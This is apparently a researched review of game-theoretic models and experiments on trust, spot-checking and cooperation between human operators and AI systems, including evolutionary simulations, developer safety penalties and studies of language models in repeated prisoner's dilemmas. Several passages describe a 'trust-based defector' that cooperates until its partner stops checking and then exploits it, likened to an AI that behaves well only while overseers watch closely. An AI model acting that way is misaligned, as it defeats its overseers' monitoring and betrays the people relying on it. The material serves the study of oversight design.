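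A harder problem arises when checking is impossible. The operator then makes no decision about whether to check, so the absence of checks is not evidence of trust or distrust. Anyone who measures trust only by counting checks could therefore conclude that trust was highest when the machine had become too opaque to inspect. The measure makes sense only where checking is possible, and comparisons between two operators are fair only if both face about the same monitoring cost.

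### The trust-based cooperator and the trust-based defector

Han and colleagues use this definition in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so R = 1, T = 2, S = −1 and P = 0. By default, a relationship lasts 50 rounds, and a player loses 0.25 each time they check what the other player did in a round.

A *trust-based cooperator* starts by playing tit-for-tat, checking its partner's move every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, three by default, the trust-based cooperator cooperates without checking every round. It checks each later round with probability p, here 0.25, and returns to tit-for-tat if it finds a defection. A *trust-based defector* cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then defects in every later round.

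Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and check every round. Each check deducts 0.25 from a payoff of 1, so each player earns 0.75 a round. Two trust-based cooperators also cooperate throughout, but each checks only in the first 3 rounds and, on average, a quarter of the other 47. Those 14.75 checks deduct about 3.69 in total, or 0.07 a round, so each player earns about 0.93 a round.

When a trust-based cooperator meets a trust-based defector, both cooperate for three rounds. From the fourth round, the defector exploits the cooperator, gaining 2 per round while the cooperator loses 1, until the cooperator makes a spot check. The chance of a check is one in four each round, so the exploitation lasts four rounds on average. Both then defect for the rest of the relationship. The defector earns 2.25 from the opening rounds and an average of 8 from exploitation, for a total of 10.25. This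 is far less than the roughly 46 a trust-based cooperator would have earned in the same position.

The exploited player finishes with −12.5. It loses only 4 to exploitation and another 10.75 over the next 43 rounds, when it has returned to tit-for-tat and loses 0.25 a round checking on a player it already knows is a cheat. A real operator would probably cancel the subscription, so the model may well overestimate the loss from misplaced trust.

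The choice of p matters a good deal. With everything else as in the default case, the averages are as follows.

| Chance of a spot check (p) | Payoff per round between two trust-based cooperators | Rounds of exploitation by a trust-based defector | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 21 | 0.90 |
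| 0.02 | 0.98 | 31 | 1.27 |

Checking one round in four instead of every round raises the cooperators' payoff by 0.18 a round. Reducing checks further, to one round in fifty, adds only about 0.05 more and makes exploitation last nearly eight times as long. When the probability of checking, p, is below about 0.035, or one check in 29 rounds, a player facing a trust-based cooperator earns more by betraying it than by being honest.

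### When trust spreads

To see which strategies last, Han and colleagues put both trust-based strategies into a population of 100 players, together with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. Players meet at random, play the repeated game and sometimes copy one another, slightly favouring those who earn more. Under the default settings, a player who compares strategies with another copies that player with a probability of 50% if they earn the same, and 52.5% if the other earns a full point more per round. Players try a random strategy so rarely that the population nearly always ends up using a single strategy before anyone tries another. The researchers therefore measure a strategy's success by the share of time in which everybody uses it.

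Trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy when a check costs between 0 and about 0.3. If checking is free, tit-for-tat does about as well, because skipping checks saves nothing. As the cost rises, tit-for-tat becomes rare, and at high costs the population mostly defects. Adding the two trust-based strategies raises the overall level of cooperation even when a check costs nearly as much as cooperating. The gain is small when checks cost little, because tit-for-tat already keeps most players cooperating.

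Even a population of trust-based cooperators can become vulnerable to defectors. In such a population, a player who always cooperates and never checks earns 1 a round, while the trust-based cooperators earn 0.93. If others copy that player, spot checks become rare, and the next defector can exploit the players who don't check.

The stakes also matter. Han and colleagues varied the game's payoffs while keeping the cost of a check the same. When they cut the payoffs to a tenth, unconditional defection was the most common strategy, because checking cost too much compared with what cooperation could earn. When they multiplied the payoffs by a thousand and relationships lasted about 20 rounds, trust-based defection was by far the most common. They explain that cooperators could not make up the loss from a few rounds of exploitation at those stakes. In longer relationships, trust-based cooperation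 remained the most common strategy even at high stakes. On this model, an operator has most reason to check less often when the work is routine, of moderate value and will continue for years, and least reason when there are only a few very large transactions.

Han and colleagues also varied how often trust-based cooperators made spot checks. Checking very often removed their advantage over tit-for-tat. When they checked very rarely, tit-for-tat replaced them if the cost of checking was low, trust-based defectors if it was moderate, and unconditional defectors if it was high. Whenever checking had a cost, they did best at an intermediate frequency. When the cost was low and trust-based cooperators rarely checked, adding the trust-based strategies even reduced cooperation, because tit-for-tat players had been doing well without them.

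This is a severe test for trust because the trust-based defector is assumed to have the same threshold as the trust-based cooperator, so it starts defecting exactly when its partner stops checking every round. A seller would normally have to study its customers to learn when they start checking less often, so Han and colleagues suggest that customers should avoid revealing this.

### Other games and honest mistakes

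The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of these games for cooperation. Perret and colleagues put the same five strategies into chicken, which they call the snowdrift game, and into stag hunts. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0 and varied T and S. Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games, but it raised the overall level of cooperation most when the temptation to defect was high and had almost no effect on it in stag hunts.

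In a stag hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Reciprocal strategies help cooperation get started, but once it is established, players who always cooperate do best because they avoid the effort of checking. For example, once an operator and a machine have both switched to labelled receipts, neither has a reason to switch back, so checking would prevent little. Perret and colleagues infer that making monitoring easier would help cooperation less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

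This changes when players make mistakes. Perret and colleagues gave each player a small chance of doing the opposite of what its strategy required. A single slip between two tit-for-tat players starts a run of retaliation. A trust-based cooperator misses any slip in a round it doesn't check, so it keeps cooperating. Suppose an otherwise honest partner slips 2% of the time. Over the 47 rounds after the threshold, a player who checks every round has about a 61% chance of catching at least one slip, compared with about 21% for a player who checks a quarter of the time.

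When players could make mistakes, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation in stag hunts too. In the prisoner's dilemma, they helped most when the error rate was 2% or 3%. Unconditional defection became more common as errors increased, but the trust-based strategies still helped at error rates of up to 10%. The best amount of checking depended on the game. Cutting the probability of checking, p, from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in chicken and stag hunts but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where players who overlook mistakes also overlook deliberate defection.

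This matters for machines that fail at random as well as for those that exploit people. An operator who abandons a good accounting program over one misread invoice loses more than the invoice was worth. But if Perret and colleagues' trust-based cooperator catches a slip, it plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the relationship and never trusts that partner again. The researchers acknowledge that real trust can recover, and that a model with recovery might produce more cooperation or give cheats a second chance.

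### Users and developers

In both models, the two players draw on the same strategies and copy each other. A customer can't copy a software company, so Bashir and colleagues model users and developers as separate populations. A developer's product is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Users can always adopt, never adopt, play tit-for-tat, or play a version of trust-based cooperation. They can also play the reverse of trust-based cooperation, in which a user who has seen several unsafe rounds stops adopting and checks only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

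A developer earns b for each round in which a user adopts its product, and spends c a round if it makes the product safe. A developer whose unsafe product is in use pays a penalty v, which stands for fines and legal liability. In most of the simulations, b is 4, c is 0.5 and a relationship lasts r = 10 rounds.

Suppose first that users always adopt and never check. A safe developer earns b − c per round and an unsafe one earns b − v, where c is the amount saved by being unsafe and v is the penalty for it. Safety is at least as profitable only if v is at least c. For example, if being unsafe saves 0.5 per round, the penalty must be at least 0.5 per round.

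Now suppose that users check and leave after one unsafe round. A safe developer earns b − c in each of r rounds, and an unsafe one earns b − v once. Safety is at least as profitable if

r(b − c) ≥ b − v.

With the figures above and no penalty, the left side is 35 and the right side is 4. A relationship of two rounds would be enough to make safety worthwhile. If safety were much more expensive, at 3.8 a round, a developer facing no penalty would need 20 rounds.

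As long as b exceeds c, the left side grows with every additional round while the right side stays the same. Longer relationships therefore favour safety and reduce the penalty needed to support it, because an unsafe developer has more future custom to lose. Bashir and colleagues comment that longer horizons leave unsafe strategies attractive unless penalties grow to match, but their own inequality implies the opposite.

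Penalties matter so much in the simulations because fewer users check when developers are safe. Checking then lowers a user's payoff without changing what the user does, so users who always adopt do better, and others copy them. Eventually too few users check for the risk of losing customers to deter unsafe development, and the penalty is the only deterrent left.

A few vigilant users can prevent this. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, everyone starts by adopting, and a share x of users never check. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from those users and an average of 0.39 from the rest, who leave after the first of ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5, so being unsafe pays more only if x is above about 89%. If at least 11% or so of users check, they protect everyone, though each of them would be better off leaving the checking to others.

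Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes for very large populations:

- *Unsafe products that nobody uses.* This outcome is stable if an unsafe product harms its users.
- *Unsafe products that everybody uses.* This is stable if an unsafe product is still better than none and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.
- *Safe products that everybody uses.* This is stable if the penalty is higher than the cost of safety.

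If unsafe products are harmful and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, universal disuse and safe, universal use are both stable, and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Nobody checks in any of the three outcomes. The trust-based strategies affect which outcome a population reaches and how fast, but they don't change which outcomes are possible.

The outcome depended on the cost of checking. When the penalty was 0.1, well below the cost of safety, and checks cost little, developers became safe and most users adopted the strategy of staying away after repeated unsafe rounds. When a check cost 0.5, safety repeatedly rose and collapsed. When it cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users abandoned the product.

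In another set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying. Each of 100 users and 100 developers kept a running estimate of what each strategy had earned, usually chose the best, and occasionally tried another at random. This experimentation kept several kinds of user in the population, including a few who checked, and safe development survived at higher monitoring costs. When users and developers experimented in 10% of rounds rather than 1%, 56% of developers still built safe products at a monitoring cost of 2, which is half of what a user gains from a safe product.

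Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make AI systems easy to check, for example through independent audits, and should set penalties for unsafe development that outweigh what it saves. The advice about penalties follows directly from the comparison of v with c. The advice about checking is less well supported, partly because developers in their model never change their behaviour. No developer can be safe only until its users relax, so a trusting user's later spot checks never find anything wrong. Yet this is how the trust-based defector behaves, and Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well only while its overseers are watching closely.

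Cheaper checking can do harm when both sides think ahead. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, model an overseer who decides from moment to moment whether to approve funds for an agent, such as a country receiving foreign aid. The agent's effort gradually affects the quality of its work, which only an inspection can reveal. A good result makes another inspection pointless for a while, so the overseer pauses after each inspection. The agent makes no effort while the overseer's confidence is high, and inspections resume only when that confidence has fallen far enough. Lowering the cost of inspection tempts the overseer to inspect more. The agent then gains less from the relationship and has less reason to work for it, so equilibria in which it makes some effort can disappear.

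The contrast with the trust-based cooperator comes largely from what each overseer can commit to. Achim and Knoepfle's overseer inspects only when the information is worth the effort at that moment. If it could promise to inspect at a fixed rate, an arrangement could exist in which the agent always worked and always received approval. The trust-based cooperator has, in effect, made such a promise, because its p stays at 0.25 even if its partners have been honest for years. An operator who wants that protection may need to follow a rule, such as checking a random sample of entries every month, even when checking seems a waste of time.

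### From simulated players to real users

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions leads to a result, and sometimes that a plausible argument has a gap. For instance, few people would guess that trust could be common in stag hunts but make no difference to the outcome. But none of these models includes real users. The researchers chose the monitoring costs, thresholds and payoffs, and different choices can turn cooperation into defection. Neither Han and colleagues nor Perret and colleagues let p or the threshold evolve, so they don't show that players would arrive at a sensible amount of checking on their own. The models also assume that people copy whoever earns more, but users rarely know how much others have gained from a chatbot. Han and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for experiments to test.

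Goeschl and Jarke's experiment tests a central part of the idea in a game between people. In Heidelberg, 152 people played a trust game for 12 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. If the first player chose not to rely on the second, both got 15 tokens. If the first player relied on the second and the second honoured that trust, the first got 30 tokens and the second got 25. If the second player exploited the first, the first got 5 and the second got 50. In one group, first players always learned what the second player had done. In another they could find out for free, and in a third they had to pay 5 tokens to find out.

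When checking was free, first players checked all 233 times that they relied on their partner. When it cost 5 tokens, they checked 119 out of 254 times, or 46.9%. They checked often in the early rounds and only sporadically later, and from about the middle of the game they usually relied on their partner without checking. In the individual records, first players checked less only after seeing their partner behave well. Those who relied without checking also tended to express more confidence in their partner. This behavior is much like that of the trust-based cooperator, and it suggests that boredom does not explain most of the unchecked choices.

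These people's trust was visible, however, only because checks had a price. Nobody declined a free check, even with a partner who had been honest every time. The published version of the study, Goeschl and Jarke's (2017) *Trust, but verify?*, adds a condition in which first players could not find out anything at all. Players there still achieved almost half of the possible gains. If trust is defined as reduced checking, their reliance doesn't count as trust, since they had no checks to give up. That seems too strict for the ordinary meaning of the word, which is a reason to treat the definition as a measure for particular settings.

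The partners in this experiment were people, and first players might judge a program's early record differently. Perret and colleagues propose giving users a chatbot's advice and letting them pay to verify it, while the experimenter varies how often the advice is right.

First players relied on their partners about as often when checks cost money (70.6% of the time) as when they were free (69.4%), and they were about equally confident that their partners would be honest. But second players correctly expected fewer checks as the game went on, and a significant number of them cheated in the later rounds. Where checks cost money, first players' share of the joint earnings fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six. In the other two groups, their share in the last six rounds was nearly 45%.

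## How long a relationship must last for cooperation to pay

In Heidelberg, both the checks and the risk of losing cooperation in later rounds restrained the second players. A player who cheats has more to lose when more rounds are likely to follow. If the other player uses grim trigger, we can calculate how many rounds are enough to deter cheating, and the number is surprisingly small.

### The threshold for grim trigger

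Suppose an operator and a machine both play grim trigger. Call the continuation probability δ (delta). The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of later rounds is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T instead of R once, and P instead of R in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if the expected loss covers the gain:

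(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the game with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, a player who defects gains 7 now and loses 13 in each later round. The threshold continuation probability is therefore 7/20, or 0.35, at which a relationship lasts about one and a half rounds on average, counting the present one. With the accounts payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.5, or an average of two weeks. A weekly job with a 98% chance of continuing is far above both thresholds.

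### Why forgiveness needs a longer future

Grim trigger's threshold is low because no punishment in this game is harsher. Most operators would not want to stop cooperating with a machine permanently over one bad week. Suppose instead that after any defection both players defect for one round and then return to cooperating. A player who defects still gains 7, but now loses 13 only once, and only if there is a next round. The condition becomes 13δ ≥ 7, so δ must be at least 0.54. If both defect for two rounds, 0.39 is enough.

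Other strategies forgive a defection with some probability. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gives the thresholds for two kinds of strategy that depend only on the previous round. At the threshold, both kinds cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after mutual defection, but they differ in what they do after a round in which only one player cooperated.

In the less demanding kind, the exploiter always cooperates in the next round, and the victim does so with probability 10/17. The victim may well defect, and cooperating with a defector earns the exploiter P − S, or 17, less than defecting would. The exploiter makes up this loss only if restored cooperation, which brings 13 more per round than mutual defection, is likely to last long enough. So 13 × δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 17, which gives δ ≥ 17/30, or about 0.57.

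After one player defects and the other cooperates, a *semi-grim* strategy has both cooperate in the next round with the same probability, m. This probability must be high enough that cooperating with a defector is worth the immediate loss of 17, and 1 − m must be high enough that defecting against a cooperator is not worth the immediate gain of 7. The future benefit of cooperation must therefore be at least 17 + 7 = 24, which requires δ to be at least 24/37, or about 0.65. At that threshold, m is 17/24, or about 71%. Anwar and Georgalos cite the economist Yves Breitmoser, who found that semi-grim strategies describe people's play well when each player can see what the other did.

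| What follows a one-sided defection | Lowest δ | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect for good (grim trigger) | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Both defect for two rounds | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Both defect for one round | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| The exploiter makes peace and the victim may | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Each makes peace with the same probability (semi-grim) | 0.65 | 2.8 |

Tit-for-tat is a partial exception. Two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium at 0.35 and above, because always defecting earns the same against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger. But tit-for-tat generally fails the stricter test that the strategies in the table pass, which is that punishing must be a best response when the time comes to do it.

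### Known endings

In the last round of a game of known length, δ is zero, which is below every threshold in the table. Defecting in that round is best whatever a player believes about the other. Backward induction extends the argument for defecting to every earlier round, but each step back requires a further belief about what the other player expects, so the argument is weaker the earlier the round.

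The argument still holds when the ending is uncertain, as long as both players know the latest date on which the relationship can end. Suppose a software licence might lapse in any month but will certainly expire at the end of December. If the relationship lasts until December, both players know that it is the last round and defect. Expecting this, they also defect in November, and so on back to the first month.

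An earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described its games as having a random length with a known maximum of 15 rounds, for which theory predicts defection throughout. But nobody had told the language models about the maximum, so their cooperation rates of 89% to 95% were compatible with equilibrium play in a game of unknown length.

### Defection is always an equilibrium too

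If one player defects in every round regardless of what the other does, the other gets P by defecting and S by cooperating, and cooperating brings no later reward. Two players who always defect are therefore in equilibrium even if δ is 0.99. Cooperation can last if δ reaches the threshold, but the players must also expect each other to cooperate.

We can calculate how strong that expectation must be in a simple case. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player will either play grim trigger or always defect. One player's expected total over the whole relationship is then:

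| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always defect** | 105 | 85 |

Compared with always defecting, playing grim trigger gains 45 if the other player does the same and loses 17 otherwise. It is therefore the better choice if the chance of meeting grim trigger is above 17/62, or about 27%. With δ at 0.65 that chance must be above one half, and at 0.35 a player would have to be certain of meeting grim trigger. An operator who is unsure whether a machine will cooperate therefore needs a relationship longer than the basic threshold, or some reason to expect cooperation.

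### Whether language models respond to the future

These calculations assume that behaviour changes with δ, as people's does. *Coopshift* (2026) cites experiments by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette in which experienced players cooperated more when another round was more likely. Simple learning programs resemble people in this respect. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2023) found that largely the same factors governed cooperation in both, although the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky.

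Language models are less consistent. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, T was 10, R was 8, P was 5 and S was 0, and the players knew how many rounds there would be. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Over those nine rounds GPT-4 got 90 points and the program got none, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them 72.

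This pattern held when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the options and the cover story. When they told GPT-4 beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. It became more forgiving only when they mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

Akata and colleagues point out that permanent defection is the equilibrium in a game of known length. But GPT-4 began by cooperating and played the last round no differently from the others, so backward induction doesn't explain its behaviour. Its play also didn't change when the researchers varied the continuation probability. GPT-4 behaved much like a grim-trigger player whether or not the game's length made that sensible.

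Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested later models, from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, instead of watching whole games. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in one set of tests the chance that the game would end after each round was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

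Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the game became more likely to end, roughly as theory predicts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 each kept to one strategy at all four probabilities of ending. Llama played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at all of them, since even a 50% chance of ending leaves δ at the threshold of 0.5. Claude defected only after being exploited and cooperated again after a round of mutual defection. An operator who always defected against it would alternately score 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so defecting has the higher expected score if there is any chance that the game will end.

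Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. When the researchers told the models that there would be at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, in the last round of every game and never earlier. The other four cooperated in the last round too, although defecting would have earned them two more points without risking retaliation.

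The wording of the task could affect cooperation far more than the length of the game. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will cooperate just because the contract is long.

Mentioning the future can even reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* gave models at different stages of training the same record of past play in seven games. One prompt stated that the current round was the last. The other stated that there was a 99% chance of another round, that actions would be visible in future rounds, and that the goal was to earn as many points as possible over the long run. The second prompt raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the game and the stage of training. Because the prompts differed in several ways, the comparison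 does not isolate the effect of δ.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied only δ, the chance of another round, from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game between models. Most models had their highest earnings per round when δ was about 0.925, which gives an average of 13 rounds. Longer games helped some models and hurt others, although in theory they never make cooperation harder to sustain.

### Resets, new versions and copies

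When two people play repeated rounds together, both normally remember the previous round, but a machine may have no record of a round it played a week earlier.

Suppose the machine plays grim trigger, but its memory survives from one round to the next only with probability m. An operator who exploits it faces punishment until the relationship ends or the memory disappears, so the effective continuation probability is δ × m. If δ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.35, m must be at least 0.44 for cooperation to be worthwhile for the operator.

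Cooperation is harder to sustain if the person can reset the machine's memory. Someone who has exploited a chatbot can open a new conversation, in which the chatbot has no record of the exploitation and so cannot punish it. The threat of punishment then does not deter exploitation, however long the relationship lasts.

After a machine's memory is reset, the operator still remembers what the machine did and can withhold next week in response. Resets therefore weaken the operator's reasons to cooperate, but not those of a machine whose payoff depends on future work. They do little damage when the operator prefers good work to withholding, as most operators probably do, because the machine doesn't need to deter such an operator from withholding.

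Replacing a machine with a new version does not end the game if the payoff belongs to the firm, since the firm can still lose the customer. But the relationship lasts only as long as the version does if the payoff belongs to the machine. This hardly matters for weekly work. If a version lasts 26 weeks on average and the job has a 98% chance of continuing each week, the combined continuation probability is still about 0.94. However, if the maker announces a retirement date, that version has a known last round.

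The greater risk is that the operator's experience with the old version no longer applies. In tests by Pal and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated through a known last round, but its successor, GPT-5, defected. An operator who had learned from many fixed-length jobs that the final delivery needed no check would have been wrong after the upgrade. A new version needs the same frequent early checks as any new partner, even if its name and price stay the same.

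Copies can make cooperation easier or harder to enforce. Suppose a firm runs copies of one machine for ten operators, and each copy plays the game with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 with its operator. If the copies cheat all ten operators at once, the gains and losses grow tenfold and the threshold stays at 0.35. If one copy cheats one operator, who warns the other nine, the firm gains 7 once and loses 130 in each later round, so the threshold falls to about 0.05. If the operators never share information, each has to detect and punish cheating by its own copy.

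Operators can also treat one copy's behavior as evidence about another copy that follows the same rule, which they could not do with two human bookkeepers from the same agency. The evidence is weaker when the copies' jobs are less similar, because a copy with different instructions may behave differently.

### When the operator can't see what happened

The 0.35 threshold also assumes that each player sees every defection. Suppose the operator finds any given defection with probability d, either at once or never, and plays grim trigger from then on. A single defection now costs the machine only d × 13 per later round on average, and the threshold becomes

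δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + d(R − P)].

δ must be at least 0.68 if the operator catches one defection in four, and at least 0.84 if it catches one in ten. A δ of 0.84 means the relationship lasts more than six rounds on average. A long relationship can therefore make up for infrequent checks if the checks reveal bad work when they happen, but no relationship is long enough if d is zero.

Mistaking cooperation for defection also does harm. In an experiment by the economists Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, players saw signals of each other's actions that were correct 90% of the time. At that rate, two players who always cooperated for five rounds would have a 65% chance of at least one false signal of defection. Under grim trigger, that signal would lead to permanent defection. An operator with unreliable checks therefore has good reason to forgive, even though forgiveness requires a higher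 δ.

### People and GPT-5.2

Real operators must judge for themselves how a machine is likely to behave. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, telling them that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent. One version of GPT-4 had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with this version, and people more often took it for a human, but they did not score significantly more points.

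Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann (2026) also studied this kind of pairing in *Playing prisoner's dilemma games with a large language model*. Anwar and Georgalos added free conversation and made the length of each game uncertain.

The study's 234 participants each played seven repeated games with the 37, 30, 17 and 0 payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.8, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Three groups knew they were playing a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One group could not chat with it, one could chat for three minutes before each game, and one for two minutes before every round. A fourth group played other participants, with 40 seconds of chat before every round. Participants earned 8 pence a point in one randomly chosen game plus £5 for attending, for an average total of £14.89.

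| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat per game | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Rounds in which the participant cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Rounds in which both cooperated | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |
| The same, last three games | 52% | 83% | 82% | 70% |

One conversation before the game raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 nearly as much as talking before every round, with a difference of 0.6 percentage points. When people played each other in an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adapted, they cooperated about 11 points more if they could talk before every round than if they could talk only once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 left little to renegotiate, since it cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every group. People who could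 not chat cooperated in 50% to 65% of first rounds. Scripted messages also helped people and machines cooperate in an earlier experiment by Crandall and colleagues.

When players could chat, there was no sign that people cooperated less with a machine. They cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The gap in mutual cooperation was larger, at 14 points, because GPT-5.2 also cooperated more reliably than a human partner.

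Without chat, mutual cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Anwar and Georgalos reset GPT-5.2's memory before each game, so it could not carry over what it had learned about a participant. But each participant played the same model seven times and could learn how it tended to play. This learning may explain part of the rise, although people also tend to cooperate more with experience when they play each other.

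#### Strategies and first defections

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which of six strategies best fitted each group's choices. Without chat, 40% of participants appeared to always defect and another 40% to play grim trigger. Almost none in the other groups appeared to always defect. Grim trigger was the most common strategy among participants with one chat per game (56%). Among those who could chat with GPT-5.2 every round, unconditional cooperation was the most common (40%), and the estimated share playing tit-for-tat was zero. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy among participants with a human partner (40%).

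That contrast may mean less than it seems to, because unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until somebody defects. In the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2, only about 16% of rounds came after a defection, so there was little evidence to distinguish people who would have tolerated exploitation from people who never faced it.

Without chat, GPT-5.2's play fitted tit-for-tat best, with an estimated share of 90%. Against tit-for-tat, a player can expect to earn 105 points per game by always defecting and 150 by always cooperating. At 8 pence a point, players who always defected gave up about £3.60 in the game that counted.

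People were usually the first to defect. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the participant defected first in 99.6% of those. With one chat per game, it broke down in 27% of games, and the participant defected first in 82% of those. With chat every round, it broke down in 32%, and the participant defected first in 95% of those. GPT-5.2 then tended to punish for longer than people did. Without chat, it retaliated almost every time, for an average of 2.4 rounds.

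#### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate more often than they carried out their threats to punish. Participants who said they would cooperate if the other player did followed through 94% of the time with one chat per game and 98% with chat every round. Those who had threatened to punish did so in 50% of the 108 cases in which the other player had just defected.

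However, these figures combine both sides of the conversation, and GPT-5.2 made most of the promises and threats. With chat every round, it made about 97% of the threats and 98% of the conditional promises, so the results are mainly evidence about GPT-5.2. The people in that group stated a rule for how they would play only 26 times, and followed it 22 times. The human pairs give a better idea of how people keep their word. After committing to an action, they cooperated in the next decision 85% of the time, compared with 78% without a commitment.

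A threat that a player carries out only half the time can still deter defection. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a defector who faces a 50% chance of permanent punishment loses 26 points on average, far more than the 7 gained. With a 50% chance of a single round of punishment, the average loss is only 5.2 points, so a participant who expected no worse would have gained by defecting.

#### What the comparisons can support

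Anwar and Georgalos ran the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so only the comparison between one chat and many took place within a single laboratory. The effect of having any chat, and the difference between GPT-5.2 and a human partner, could partly reflect differences between the students in the two cities. They consider this unlikely because the recruitment, instructions and software were the same. It would be hard to explain a jump from 49% to 84% this way, but not an 8-point gap. People also had three times as long to chat with GPT-5.2 as with each other, partly to allow for its slower replies.

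The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether talking helps more with a machine than with a person. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, human pairs without chat cooperated in only 26% of rounds, but unreliable signals made cooperation riskier. For cooperation to be worthwhile there, a player had to think the other was at least 40% likely to cooperate, rather than 27%.

All the conversations were with one model under one set of instructions. The results may not generalise, since the sentence discussed earlier made other models defect almost constantly. Anwar and Georgalos also did not ask participants what they expected GPT-5.2 to do. Those who always defected may have feared that it would defect, or expected it to cooperate and hoped to profit.

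## When people exploit a machine that cooperates

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating, but some people always defected against it. Those who expected it to cooperate were trying to exploit it, though any who expected defection were only protecting themselves.

Indifference to a machine's payoff may lead people to exploit it, but not in every game. In a stag hunt, a person who gives no weight to the machine's payoff will still cooperate if they expect the machine to cooperate, because that earns them the most. Suppose instead that the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 100, R is 70, P is 30 and S is 0. A player who expects cooperation does better by returning it only if they give the other player's payoff a weight of more than 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who gives a human partner's payoff a weight of 0.5 and a machine's payoff no weight will therefore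 cooperate with the human and exploit the machine, even if they trust both equally.

The *machine penalty* is the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of the field, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call it a recurrent finding. The size of the penalty doesn't reveal its cause, which affects what a designer should do about it. Evidence that the machine reliably cooperates should reduce the penalty if people defect because they fear the machine will defect, but could increase it if they defect because they expect the machine to cooperate.

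### Asking people what they expect

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) distinguished fear from exploitation by asking participants to predict what their partner would do. Participants were recruited online in the United States. Each played one game only once, so nobody had to worry about retaliation or reputation. Their partner was either an anonymous person or an AI. The researchers described the AI as a system being developed to reason much as humans do, and its choices imitated those of human players in the same game. Each point was worth 2 cents.

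If fear explained the machine penalty, people would expect less cooperation from the AI than from a human. If exploitation explained it, they would expect similar cooperation from both, but those who expected cooperation would still cooperate less often with the AI than with a human.

In the trust game, the first player could stop at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or rely on the second player. The second player could then honour that trust, which gave each of them 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other three games, both players chose at the same time. The participant's own payoffs were:

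| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Chicken | 70 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

About 400 people played the trust game and about 200 played each of the others.

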